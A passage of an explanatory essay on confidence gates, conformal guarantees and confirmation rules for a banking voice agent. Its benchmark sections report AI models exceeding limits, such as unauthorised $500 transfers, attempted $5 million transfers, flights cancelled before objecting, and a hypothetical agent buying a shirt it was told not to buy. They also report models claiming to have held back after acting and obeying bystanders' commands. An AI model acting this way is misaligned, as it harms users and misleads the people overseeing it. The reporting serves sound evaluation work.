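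The *area under the risk-coverage curve* is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. For the ten requests, it is the average of the last column, 0.164. Ranking the requests at random would give an average of 0.30, the agent's overall error rate. A perfect ranking would put the seven correct readings first, but its area would still be 0.065 because the agent must accept some errors at high coverage.

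The difference between the real area and the perfect one is about 0.10, and this *excess area* is the fairer figure for comparing agents. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) explains that the plain area favours models that were accurate to begin with. Both figures average over levels of coverage that the bank would never use, so two scores can have the same area and differ a lot at a threshold of 0.97.

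### From a curve to a guarantee

In the table, the agent makes no errors at 0.96, but three correct readings are weak evidence that the bank's transfers above that threshold are safe. If the true error rate were 63%, the agent would still get three in a row right 5% of the time.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure accounts for this kind of luck. The bank chooses a target error rate and a small probability δ, such as 0.05, that the true error rate exceeds the target. The bank then follows these steps.

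1. Run the agent on a fresh set of labelled requests and sort them by confidence.
2. Take the confidence of the middle request as a trial threshold. Count the requests at or above it (n) and the errors among them (e).
3. Calculate the highest error rate b that the data do not rule out.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold. If not, try a higher one. Each trial halves the range that is left, so 5,000 requests take 13 trials.

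The third step uses the exact binomial formula:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing e or fewer errors in n requests if the true error rate is b. In the table, a threshold of 0.75 accepts seven requests, one of them an error. The observed risk is 14%, but b is 52% when δ is 0.05. Each further trial makes a lucky result more likely, so the procedure divides δ by the number of trials.

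Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on an image classifier that labelled 93.5% of small pictures correctly, using only its top probability as the score. They asked for an error rate of at most 1%, with δ at 0.001, and used about 5,000 labelled pictures to find the threshold. On pictures held back for testing, the classifier answered 79% of the time, and 0.92% of its answers were wrong.

The guarantee holds for any score, because a bad one only lowers coverage or leaves b above the target. But the search assumes that risk falls as the threshold rises. Where risk rises instead, as it does in the table, the search can miss the best threshold.

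Later methods search for the threshold differently. *Learn then Test* (2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests, and uses the same exact binomial calculation for selective classification. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) fixes a list of thresholds before anyone looks at the calibration labels, and divides δ among them. It also describes a variant that picks one threshold on separate development data and tests only that one, so that test can use all of δ. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) covers errors that differ in size, which would let the bank count a transfer 35,000 rupees too high as worse than one 50 rupees too high.

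### Acting only when one reading is left

*Conformal prediction* gives the agent a set of plausible readings instead of a single reading with a score. Suppose the bank accepts that the set will miss the right reading 10% of the time. It takes 99 past requests and records the probability the agent gave to the correct reading of each. The tenth lowest of these probabilities becomes the cut-off. (With n requests and a miss rate of α, the cut-off is the α(n + 1)th lowest, rounded down.) For a new request, the set contains every reading whose probability is at least the cut-off.

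If the cut-off is 0.30, two readings of the customer's call remain in the set, "fifty" at 0.52 and "fifteen" at 0.45. The agent acts only if exactly one reading remains, so it asks the customer to choose between them: "Fifteen or fifty thousand?" If the phone line were clearer and "fifty" scored 0.97, the agent would send the money. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) brought conformal prediction to robots whose plans come from a language model.

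The 10% miss rate applies to all requests, but the error rate among the agent's actions can be much higher. Out of 1,000 requests, about 100 sets will miss the right reading. If the agent acts on the 400 requests whose sets contain a single reading, and all the misses are among them, about a quarter of its actions are wrong.

*Conformal risk control* drops the sets and limits wrong actions directly. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, use it to stop attackers from slipping false values into tool calls, but the same formula works for misheard requests. It selects the most permissive threshold τ that satisfies

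$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1\right) \le \alpha$$

Here L is 1 if the agent would have acted wrongly on a past request and 0 otherwise. The added 1 treats the next request as certain to go wrong. In the earlier batch of 100 calls, a threshold of 0.9 led to six wrong actions, so the left-hand side is 7/101, or about 7%. This is a share of all requests, whereas 10% of the transfers the agent made were wrong.

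*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to the error rate among actions. This extension needed a new proof because the standard one assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss, but it can, as in the example of the ten requests.

Conformal guarantees of this kind hold on average over the calibration samples the bank might have drawn, so a bank with an unlucky sample can exceed its target without knowing it. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound is stricter because it keeps the probability of exceeding the target to at most δ.

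Which error a guarantee limits also matters. Malagnino and colleagues calibrate T-Lens to block about 5% of the calls that users need. This limits needless interruptions but not the number of wrong calls that get through.

### Training a model to abstain

So far, the bank has added a threshold to a model that was already trained. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) instead trained a network to predict and abstain at the same time. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes the network's three outputs. The first is a prediction, and the second is a score between 0 and 1 that determines whether to use it. The third predicts on every training example, so that the network doesn't learn only from the easy cases it accepts. Deep Gamblers, another method from 2019, adds "abstain" to the possible answers and trains the network to choose it when unsure.

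The gains over a plain threshold were modest. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) compares error rates on the small pictures when each method answers 90% of the time. A plain threshold on the top probability gave 2.89%, SelectiveNet 2.43% and Deep Gamblers 2.19%. Self-adaptive training, which uses the network's own predictions to correct its training targets, reached 1.93%. Part of that lead came from its network making fewer errors even without abstaining. Networks trained to abstain also ranked inputs better by their ordinary class scores than by the special abstention output.

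In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on pictures from 100 categories, an *ensemble* that averaged five separately trained networks closed more of the gap to perfect ranking than self-adaptive training did. Running a second speech recogniser and checking whether the two agree is a small version of the same idea.

Zhang and colleagues describe a method that first teaches a language model to abstain when uncertain and then restores the general abilities it lost in the process. A bank that rents its model can't retrain it this way, but it can train a smaller model to supervise the rented one.

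Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, built such a controller. It chooses among asking the user, searching for information, taking a reversible action and taking an irreversible one. To train it, they paused agents at 1,036 points in simulated tasks and tried every permitted option from each point, so the controller could learn what would have happened if the agent had asked instead of acting. It predicts the success, cost and risk of serious error for each option, and picks the option with the best combination. Under the same test conditions, it beat a rule adapted from *Calibrate-Then-Act*, an earlier threshold-based method, by 0.14 points on the benchmark's overall score. Liu and colleagues do not assume that its predictions are calibrated probabilities, and the controller has no guaranteed error rate.

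### Recalibration and the ranking

A bank that wants to apply the cost rule still needs true probabilities. It can get closer to them by *recalibrating*, which means fitting a formula that converts raw scores into better estimates. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples, with s as the raw score and a and b as the fitted numbers:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

*Temperature scaling* works on the model's raw outputs z for the competing readings, before the model converts them into probabilities. It divides each of them by the same number T:

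$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A T above 1 evens out the probabilities, which helps if the model is overconfident.

As long as a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so the risk-coverage curve doesn't change. Scaling may turn 0.99 into 0.90 and 0.93 into 0.80, but at a coverage of 70%, the bank's agent would still act on the same seven requests and make the same mistake.

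Temperature scaling is a partial exception, because its effect on the top probability depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the rivals. Suppose the top reading of one request has a probability of 0.60 and 40 rivals at 0.01 each, while the top reading of another has 0.58 and a single rival at 0.42. With T set to 2, the first falls to 0.16 and the second only to 0.54, so the second now ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot report that such swaps can improve the ranking, but only slightly. They advise against *histogram binning*, which gives all scores within a range the same value and so loses the order among them.

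Subramani and colleagues tested MICE with a heavy penalty for mistakes. The agent got 1 point for a correct call, 0 for doing nothing and −9 for a wrong call, which puts the threshold for acting at 0.9. An agent based on Llama3-8B lost 0.323 points per request when it used the raw probability of the call as its confidence. Recalibrating that probability cut the calibration error from 0.184 to about 0.04 but raised the score only to zero, the same as never acting. MICE was no better calibrated, but it also used information from the model's intermediate layers and scored 0.024. A gate that let through only the correct calls would have scored more than 0.35. On tools missing from its training data, MICE did no better than the recalibrated probabilities.

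### When the callers change

These guarantees all assume that new requests resemble the ones used for calibration. Bounds like Geifman and El-Yaniv's assume that both are drawn independently from the same distribution. Conformal methods need only *exchangeability*, meaning that the new request could just as well have been one of the calibration requests. If a caller has an accent or a language mix that the calibration set lacks, both assumptions fail and the guarantee does not apply to her call.

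The error rate can exceed its limit even if the agent never meets a new accent. Suppose 90% of its actions are for callers it misreads 0.5% of the time, and 10% are for callers it misreads 5% of the time. The overall error rate is 0.95%, within a limit of 1%. If an advertising campaign changes the mix of callers so that each group accounts for half of the actions, the overall rate rises to 2.75%, although the rate within each group stays the same.

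Malagnino and colleagues measured how such a change affects a threshold. They set T-Lens to block 5% of needed calls on requests written by experts. On requests contributed by users, it blocked 18.8% of needed calls, and an entropy-based gate set the same way blocked 15.5%. Here the change mainly caused needless blocking, but it can also let more errors past the threshold. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on increasingly corrupted pictures and on tissue samples from a different hospital than the one used for training. As the inputs moved further from the training data, the classifiers fell further behind perfect ranking and made more of their errors with high confidence.

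The direct remedy is to collect and label requests from the new callers and calibrate again. A new threshold is enough if the score still ranks their requests well. Otherwise, the threshold can keep the error rate within the promised limit only by stopping most of their requests.

### How many calls a promise takes

Calibrating again takes more data than one might expect. Suppose the bank wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the agent's transfers are wrong. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n transfers would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% when

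$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

So the bank needs 299 transfers without an error. With one error it needs 473, and with two it needs 628. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 transfers without an error.

Only requests on which the agent would act count towards these totals. If the agent acts on 60% of calls, the bank has to label about 500 to get 299. For 299 to be enough, the bank also has to choose the threshold on other data. If it uses the same 1,000 calls to search for a threshold and to establish the guarantee, Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure takes ten trials, each with a δ of 0.005, and the number of error-free calls the bank needs rises to 528.

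A good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent that gets only 0.5% of its transfers wrong, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 299 without an error. For it to pass reliably, the test must use a larger sample and allow a few errors.

Conformal risk control needs fewer requests because its guarantee is weaker. With n requests, the lowest rate of wrong actions it can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so 99 requests without a wrong action are enough for 1%. The guarantee holds only on average, and the rate is measured as a share of all requests.

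A low overall error rate also doesn't guarantee a low rate in a small group. Rahman and colleagues prove this for different types of field in a tool call, and the same arithmetic applies to groups of callers. If a group accounts for 12% of the agent's actions, its error rate can be about 8% even when the overall rate is 1%.

A promise to each group therefore requires 299 error-free transfers from each. If a language mix makes up 2% of calls and the agent acts on 60% of those calls, the bank would have to sample about 25,000 calls at random to get 299 transfers, or recruit such callers on purpose. If the bank wants 95% confidence that the promises to six groups all hold at once, it can divide δ equally among them, which raises the requirement to 477 error-free transfers per group.

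Rahman and colleagues had this problem with passwords and other credentials, which were so rare in their data that no calibration set had more than 22 examples. The lowest error rate they could guarantee for credentials averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. Their solution is to pool rare types and set one threshold for the pool. The bank could do the same with its smaller language groups, but the guarantee would then cover only the pool, and one group within it could still have far more wrong transfers than the others.

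## The case for letting the consequences of the action decide

A bank that confirms every transfer doesn't need a confidence score, so it doesn't have to collect calibration calls for each accent and language mix. It carries out harmless requests, such as a balance enquiry, without asking the caller to confirm.

The main argument for letting the consequences decide is that a confidence gate lets confident mistakes through. In the made-up batch of 100 calls, no threshold could have stopped the six most confident misreadings without also stopping 54 correct readings. If the agent asks before acting, the caller at least has a chance to catch a misreading.

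A fixed rule is also easy to predict and to audit. The customer learns that no money leaves her account unless she confirms the transfer, and an auditor can search the log for transfers that lack a matching confirmation. To audit a confidence gate, the auditor would need the score, the threshold and evidence that the score was reliable for customers like her, and the supplier may have changed the model since the transfer.

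Finally, all callers get the same questions when the agent confirms everything. Under a confidence gate, a caller whose accent lowers the agent's scores has to answer more questions, and a caller whom the agent confidently misunderstands suffers more wrong transfers. Confirming everything removes the difference in questions but only shrinks the difference in wrong transfers. In the earlier example, callers who mixed languages had 15 wrong transfers and the others had 5. If callers catch 90% of the mistakes, these numbers fall to 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so callers who mix languages still have three times as many.

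### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Like the older telephone systems, the bank's agent can confirm explicitly, by asking a yes/no question, or implicitly, by stating what it understood as it moves on ("Sending fifty thousand to your brother. Anything else today?"). With explicit confirmation, the agent holds the transfer until the caller says yes, while with implicit confirmation it takes anything except an objection as consent.

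Implicit confirmation takes only a few extra words, but it depends on the caller to interrupt. It works only if she is listening, the agent stops when she speaks, and there is still time to stop the transfer. For a consequential action such as a transfer, the agent therefore has to wait a while between announcing it and carrying it out.

With either kind, the caller can correct only what she hears. If the agent asks "Shall I go ahead?", a caller who said fifteen will say yes, because she assumes the agent heard fifteen.

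### Which actions need a question

Designers usually sort actions by how easily someone can reverse them, how much money is involved, and who bears the loss if they go wrong. *The human-in-the-loop (HITL) pattern for voice agents* (Hall, 2026), a guide from the voice-software company LiveKit, would let an agent handle a $50 billing question alone but involve a human in a $5,000 refund. The agent proposes actions like the refund, and a human must approve them before anything irreversible happens. The guide suggests that people review a 5–20% sample of low-risk actions.

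The cost rule from the case for confidence can also set the thresholds. Take 1,000 requests, of which the agent misreads 50. An explicit question costs 1 and catches 90% of the misreadings. Suppose an implicit confirmation costs 0.2 and catches half.

| Harm of one wrong action, in questions | Cost of acting at once | Cost of confirming implicitly | Cost of confirming explicitly |
|---|---|---|---|
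| 2 | 100 | 250 | 1,010 |
| 10 | 500 | 450 | 1,050 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 2,700 | 1,500 |

With these figures, the agent should act at once if a mistake would be less bad than asking 8 questions, confirm implicitly if it would be as bad as asking 8 to 40, and confirm explicitly if it would be worse than asking 40. A transfer between the customer's own accounts might belong in the lowest tier, because she can move the money back. The amount alone is a poor guide to the right tier, because a small payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover and ten small payments can add up to a large one.

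### Who pays for a wrong purchase

People are now arguing over this rule in online shopping. In November 2026, OpenAI launched a payment service for its shopping agents that requires a security check for every purchase, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). In *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. JPMorgan has a stricter policy. It blocks agents from shopping with card details that customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

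Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that requiring users to approve every purchase will not last and shouldn't, because an agent that needs such approval is only "a faster checkout button". Wagman would have users approve the instruction instead of each transaction. The instruction would also list the cases in which the agent must ask first, such as anything nonrefundable. The consequences of a purchase would still determine whether the agent asks, but it would ask less often.

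OpenAI, too, expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes similar controls, with spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. These limits all concern the purchase, not how sure the agent is that it understood the request.

Wagman's example of a bad purchase is a family holiday. The agent stays within its $5,000 budget but books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend, and accepts a counteroffer in which the airline drops the checked bags without pointing it out. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. The user would probably have caught the wrong weekend on an approval screen that showed the dates, but would have caught the missing bags only if the screen listed them.

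It is unclear who should bear such a loss. The agent can't, because US law does not hold software responsible, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that major banks warn customers they may have to pay if an agent they authorised misunderstands them. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, which relies mainly on the head of a technology company, likewise says that banks treat such a purchase as authorised. It says American Express is the only credit card provider that covers incorrect purchases by agents.

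Others would make a different party bear the loss. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney said at a banking conference that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. Wagman suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The card industry did something similar when it made companies that had not adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave them a strong reason to upgrade.

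When a company lets an agent act without asking depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose a wrong transfer is as bad for the customer as being asked 100 questions, but the bank only has to handle one complaint, which is as bad for it as 5 questions. A bank that counts only its own losses will let the agent act at once, although by the figures in the table the agent should confirm explicitly. The bank therefore has to count the customer's loss as well as its own.

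Records of what the user approved also matter. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using access the user granted weeks earlier. The retailer sees a valid order, while the instruction not to buy stays in the AI provider's records. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require such agents to keep real-time records but would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved.

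A confirmation just before the purchase would let the user refuse the shirt and would leave evidence of what she agreed to. That evidence can also count against a user. If the bank's customer says yes to "fifty thousand" without listening, the log will record that she approved the wrong amount.

### Obeying the wrong person

An agent can recognise every word correctly and still be wrong to act on them. Suppose the customer's brother calls out "Transfer fifty thousand to my account" while she is on the phone. The recogniser may correctly assign the words a confidence of 99%, and a gate that checks only this score would allow the transfer.

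*Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) introduces a test for such cases called VGBench. It has 400 pairs of recordings in which the user of a wearable device starts a session. The user then gives a command in one recording, and a bystander gives the same command in the other. The bystander speaks from farther away, after a 0.6-second pause. The agent should call a tool when the user gives the command and stay silent when the bystander does.

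None of the six models tested stayed silent for more than 14% of the bystanders' commands. Step-Audio-R1.1 chose the right tool for 96% of the users' commands but stayed silent for only 1% of the bystanders'. Google's Gemini-3.8-flash chose the right tool for 80% of the users' commands and stayed silent for 7% of the bystanders'.

VGBench also includes 395 recordings in which the user says one thing to the assistant and another to a person nearby, in either order. The models responded to only the remark meant for them in 32% to 41% of cases. Qwen3-Omni tended to act on whichever remark came first and Gemini tended to act on the later one, while Step-Audio often responded to both.

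Training on similar examples greatly improved how Qwen3-Omni handled bystanders. The trained version stayed silent for 73 of 80 bystander commands and chose the right tool for all 80 of the users' commands. But it relied partly on how far away the speaker sounded. When the bystander sounded close, it stayed silent only half the time, and only 35% of the time if there was also no pause. It would therefore often act on a command from a brother sitting next to the customer. The voices in this part of the test were synthetic, so results might differ in real rooms.

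Confirmation helps here if the customer hears the question and objects, but not if her brother also gives the confirmation. A check such as Face ID is safer because it ties the approval to the account holder. On a phone call, the bank could send the question to the customer's app instead of accepting a yes from anyone on the line.

### Acting before the caller has finished

The agent can also get the words right but not have all of them yet. If it sends the money before the customer can correct "fifty" to "fifteen", it sends the wrong amount, however confident it was that the customer said "fifty".

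In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often voice agents act this early. They asked 12 people to speak requests naturally and collected 100 recordings that included hesitations and changes of mind. They then played the recordings to six systems that could call simulated tools for travel, finance, housing and shopping.

| System | First tool call came before the speaker finished | Completed requests with a self-correction |
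|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 10.8% | 58.8% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 16.9% | 35.3% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 17.9% | 47.1% |
| Ultravox | 23.2% | 35.3% |
| Grok | 41.6% | 29.4% |

In one recording, the speaker changed the destination from Rome to Milan and the date from June 1 to June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 called its tool with Rome as the destination 2.27 seconds before the speaker had finished. A search for flights to Rome does no harm, but a payment made that early might be impossible to recover.

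Such failures have causes besides early calls. The sixth system, a cascade, completed 17.6% of the requests with a self-correction. Lin and colleagues explain that its recogniser, Whisper, may finalise the original words before the correction arrives, so the language model never receives the correction.

Gemini Live 3.1 also said nothing in 22 of the 100 scenarios, yet it called tools in 86% of those. An agent that behaves like this can't be trusted to ask for confirmation before it acts. The bank has to put the confirmation check in the software that carries out the transfer, so that a tool call without a recorded yes has no effect.

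At least one commercial product is designed to make tool calls before it is sure the user has finished speaking. Deepgram's *Speculative replies & turn confirmation* describes how the speech company's Voice Agent starts preparing a reply once it is moderately confident that the user has stopped. It waits until it is more confident before speaking the reply, but by default it sends tool calls immediately. Most tools only look up data, and calling them early makes the agent respond faster.

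Deepgram illustrates the danger with a caller who says "that's all I need" and is about to ask for a human when the agent hangs up. The system can then cancel the request to hang up, but the call has already ended.

To prevent this, a developer can mark a function so that it waits until the system confirms the end of the turn. Lookups then run early while irreversible actions wait, so the timing depends on the consequences of the action. The developer has to mark every function that needs to wait, because an unmarked call runs immediately even if a marked one is waiting ahead of it.

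The system also waits only for a set time, then treats the turn as finished regardless of its confidence and sends the pending calls. A customer who says "fifty" and then pauses too long could still lose her money. If the agent also has to read the amount back and get a yes, she has another chance to correct it.

*Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) found that only 13 of 91 evaluations check the record of executed actions or the state of an outside system. VGBench compares the agent's intended calls with the correct ones but does not execute them, and Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 uses simulated services, so neither can show how often an agent's mistakes would cause lasting harm in a real bank.

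### What each rule costs

This comparison of the two rules applies the earlier figures to 1,000 transfers. The agent misreads 50 requests, a wrong transfer costs 100, a question costs 1, and confirmation catches 90% of errors. Acting on every request would cost 5,000. Confirming every request takes 1,000 questions and leaves five wrong transfers, for a total cost of 1,500.

Now let a confidence gate ask only about the least confident fifth, which is 200 requests. If q is the share of the 50 errors that fall in this fifth, callers catch 45q of them. The cost is

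$$200 + 100\,(50 - 45q) = 5{,}200 - 4{,}500q$$

| Share of errors in the least confident fifth (q) | Wrong transfers left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no better than chance) | 41 | 4,300 |
| 50% | 27.5 | 2,950 |
| 80% | 14 | 1,600 |
| 100% | 5 | 700 |

The gate is better than confirming everything only if q exceeds about 82%, so at least 42 of the 50 errors must fall among those 200 requests.

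This is a demanding standard. If the scores of right and wrong readings follow two bell curves of equal width, a q of 82% requires an AUROC of about 0.91. The highest AUROC in Ye and colleagues' tests of typed tool calls was 0.76. At that level, q would be about 54%, and the gate would cost about 2,800.

Bystanders and unfinished corrections make a high q even harder to reach. If they cause ten of the 50 errors, and the recogniser gives those ten the same confidence scores as correct readings, even a score that put all 40 misheard requests in the lowest fifth would raise q to only about 83%.

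The bank doesn't have to ask about exactly a fifth of requests. If the confidence score has an AUROC of 0.76, the bank would keep costs lowest by asking about 86% of requests, at a cost of about 1,450, which is hardly different from confirming everything. With an AUROC of 0.91, it would ask about 48%, at a cost of about 1,150. A good confidence score can therefore save many questions even when mistakes are expensive, provided the bank knows where to set the threshold.

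The comparison also depends on how often the agent misreads requests. If it misread only 10 of the 1,000, acting at once would cost 1,000 and confirming everything 1,100. With these costs, confirming everything is cheaper only if the agent misreads more than about 1.1% of requests. As agents improve, fewer kinds of action will need confirmation, but the bank has to measure the error rate before it can stop asking for it.

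### When people say yes without listening

A customer who has confirmed forty correct transfers may say yes to the forty-first without listening. Hall warns that approvals given without reading are worse than having no approval step, because they create a false sense of security. The guide gives no figures for how often this happens.

Hall's warning is too strong, given the cost figures. If callers catch a share c of the misreadings, confirming everything costs 6,000 − 5,000c, which is less than the 5,000 for acting at once as long as c is above 20%. Hall would still be right if the bank dropped its other checks because it believed callers were listening.

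Habit matters more in the comparison with a confidence gate, because people may listen more carefully to a question they rarely hear. Suppose callers catch 60% of misreadings when the agent confirms every transfer, but 90% when it asks only about the fifth of transfers it is least confident about. Confirming everything then costs 3,000, and the gate does better if q is above 49%. The score with an AUROC of 0.76, which did much worse than confirming everything before, would now do slightly better.

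Customers may still be paying attention, since only 23% of US consumers in a Visa survey cited by KSL trusted generative AI to handle payments. But the survey didn't measure how carefully they listen, and their caution may fade after months of correct transfers. A bank can measure how often callers catch mistakes by checking recordings of misread requests and counting how many were corrected. A thousand confirmed transfers would contain about 50 misreadings, enough to tell a catch rate of 90% from one of 60%.

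The bank can also combine the two rules by having its agent confirm every transfer and choose the type of question based on its confidence. Hall's guide, for instance, takes account of both the risk of an action and the model's confidence. The bank's agent can ask an ordinary yes/no question when it is sure, and "Fifteen or fifty thousand?" when it can't tell which of the two amounts the customer meant. The customer can't answer the second question with a habitual yes.

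Suppose the ordinary question costs 1 and catches 60% of misreadings, while the harder question costs 2 and catches 90%. If the agent uses the harder question for the least confident fifth of tasks and the ordinary question for the rest, the total cost is 3,200 − 1,500q, where q is the share of misreadings in that fifth. This combined rule beats ordinary confirmation of everything if q is above 13%, and even a random confidence score would put 20% of misreadings in that fifth. It also beats the confidence gate unless q is above 67%. The combined rule works with a much weaker score because the agent still asks a question when it is confident but wrong.

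## The case for leaving the judgement to the agent

A confidence gate relies on one number, and a confirmation rule relies on the type of action. An agent built on a capable language model can weigh more information together, which may include the customer's payment history, her list of payees and everything said earlier in the call. So the bank could let the agent decide when to act, ask or stop, without setting an outside rule.

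### What a fixed rule leaves out

In the customer's call, the recogniser gave a probability of 0.52 to "fifty" and 0.45 to "fifteen". Suppose these figures reflect only the sound, and her records make a transfer of fifteen thousand to her brother 20 times as likely as one of fifty thousand. The odds are then 0.45 × 20 to 0.52, or about 17 to 1 in favour of "fifteen". An agent that uses the records would calculate that "fifty" was probably a mishearing and could ask "Fifteen thousand, as usual?"

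The stakes also vary between actions of the same type. The customer can probably get money back from her brother, but not from a stranger. An ideal agent would apply the cost rule using values of p, W, Q and r specific to each request, whereas the bank has to set them in advance for whole classes of requests.

Some problems appear only after the agent starts work. An agent asked to pay a customer's brother may open the list of payees and find two brothers, or see that the brother's account number changed yesterday. A confidence score computed when the customer stopped speaking can't reflect this. *Agentic Abstention*, by Luo, Wen and Wang, distinguishes agents that stop as soon as a task turns out to be impossible from those that stop only after pointless tool calls and those that never stop.

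An agent's judgement should improve as models improve, while a fixed rule stays the same. But this argument holds only if agents notice trouble and change course before they do something irreversible.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested this with 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in a single detail of the instruction, the data or the tools. The agent should carry out one task, but decline or ask for clarification on the other, where the detail makes acting wrong. An agent that always acts or always refuses never gets both tasks in a pair right, and choosing at random gets at most 25% of pairs right on average.

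The agents worked in 42 simulated environments with 541 tools. A program checked whether the agent had taken the critical action, and a language model judged whether its final reply declined or asked. On tasks that change something, the agent passed only if both checks agreed. Language models generated the tasks, and three human reviewers each rated at least 94 of 100 sampled pairs as well designed.

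The table shows the share of pairs in which a model got both halves right, with made-up examples from the bank. The first five kinds of trigger are visible before the agent uses a tool, and the last three appear only during the work.

| Trigger | Example at the bank | Average of 17 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | A transfer with no amount | 51% | 69% |
| Ambiguous action | Two brothers on the list of payees | 39% | 53% |
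| Conflicting instructions | "Send it today, but wait until Friday" | 33% | 69% |
| High stakes | Moving all her savings to a new account | 36% | 53% |
| Missing tools | Stopping a cheque without a tool for it | 67% | 97% |
| Tool failure | The balance check returns an error | 56% | 76% |
| Conflicting evidence | Two records give different account numbers | 28% | 40% |
| Emerging risk | A fraud warning on the payee's account | 55% | 74% |

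Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 59.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was almost level at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and held back on 65.4% of those it shouldn't have. Opus completed 76.5% and held back on 79.0%. It was the only model that was better at holding back than at acting.

The first three rows are the closest to input uncertainty, and their results are poor even though the instructions were typed. On ambiguous requests, the best model got both items right in only about half the pairs.

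The models also showed little sign of weighing the stakes. They held back on 58.5% of the tasks where acting would have changed something, and on 61.8% of those that only called for a report. Seven of the 17 models refused less often when the action had side effects. A bank that relies on the agent's judgement would be counting on it to refuse more often in those cases.

### Acting first and objecting afterwards

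Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel her flight and book a window seat on the next one. A careful agent checks for a seat before it cancels. Liu and colleagues saw agents cancel first, find no suitable seat and then report the problem, which left the user with no flight. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

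Sometimes the agent acted and then claimed to have held back. This happened in 2.6% of all runs in which the agent should have held back, but it was concentrated in a few models. On tasks that change something, the rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. Both models sent unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that a required verification tool was missing.

Other failures were more common. In 19.7% of the runs, the agent went ahead without objecting. In another 17.8%, it took no critical action but never clearly declined or asked, so the user wouldn't know that anything was wrong. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance of the simulated account stopped them.

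When the trigger appeared during the work, 74% of the agents that failed had already seen it in a tool's output, so more information would not have prevented most of these late failures. A gate directly before the transfer can hold the money until the agent has finished its checks and stated any objection.

### Skill and restraint

Liu and colleagues found that a model that could do a task was no more likely to hold back on its twin, and if anything slightly less likely. They compared the two pair by pair, and the correlation averaged −0.10 across the 17 models, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship.

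Newer generations didn't reliably improve either. Newer Claude and Gemini models scored 13 and 22 points higher on holding back, respectively, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which follows 15 agents on two benchmarks, finds that recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability.

These tests date from about May 2026, and newer models have done better on a similar one. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, October 2026) used 60 pairs of tasks with identical requests, in which a difference in the environment made one task impossible. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held back on 81.7% of the impossible tasks and got both tasks right in 70.0% of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led on AgentAbstain, scored only 35.0%, so the newer test is probably not easier and GPT-6 Astra's score looks like real progress.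 Claude Opus 5 scored only 38.3%, so progress varies by model.

A stronger model can even be harder to stop from answering. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that their search tool could not answer. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 24.4% of these questions when the tool returned irrelevant passages, and 83.7% when it returned an explicit refusal. For the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. An instruction in the prompt worked better for those two, but raised the rate to only 17.3%.

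### When the missing part is in the sound

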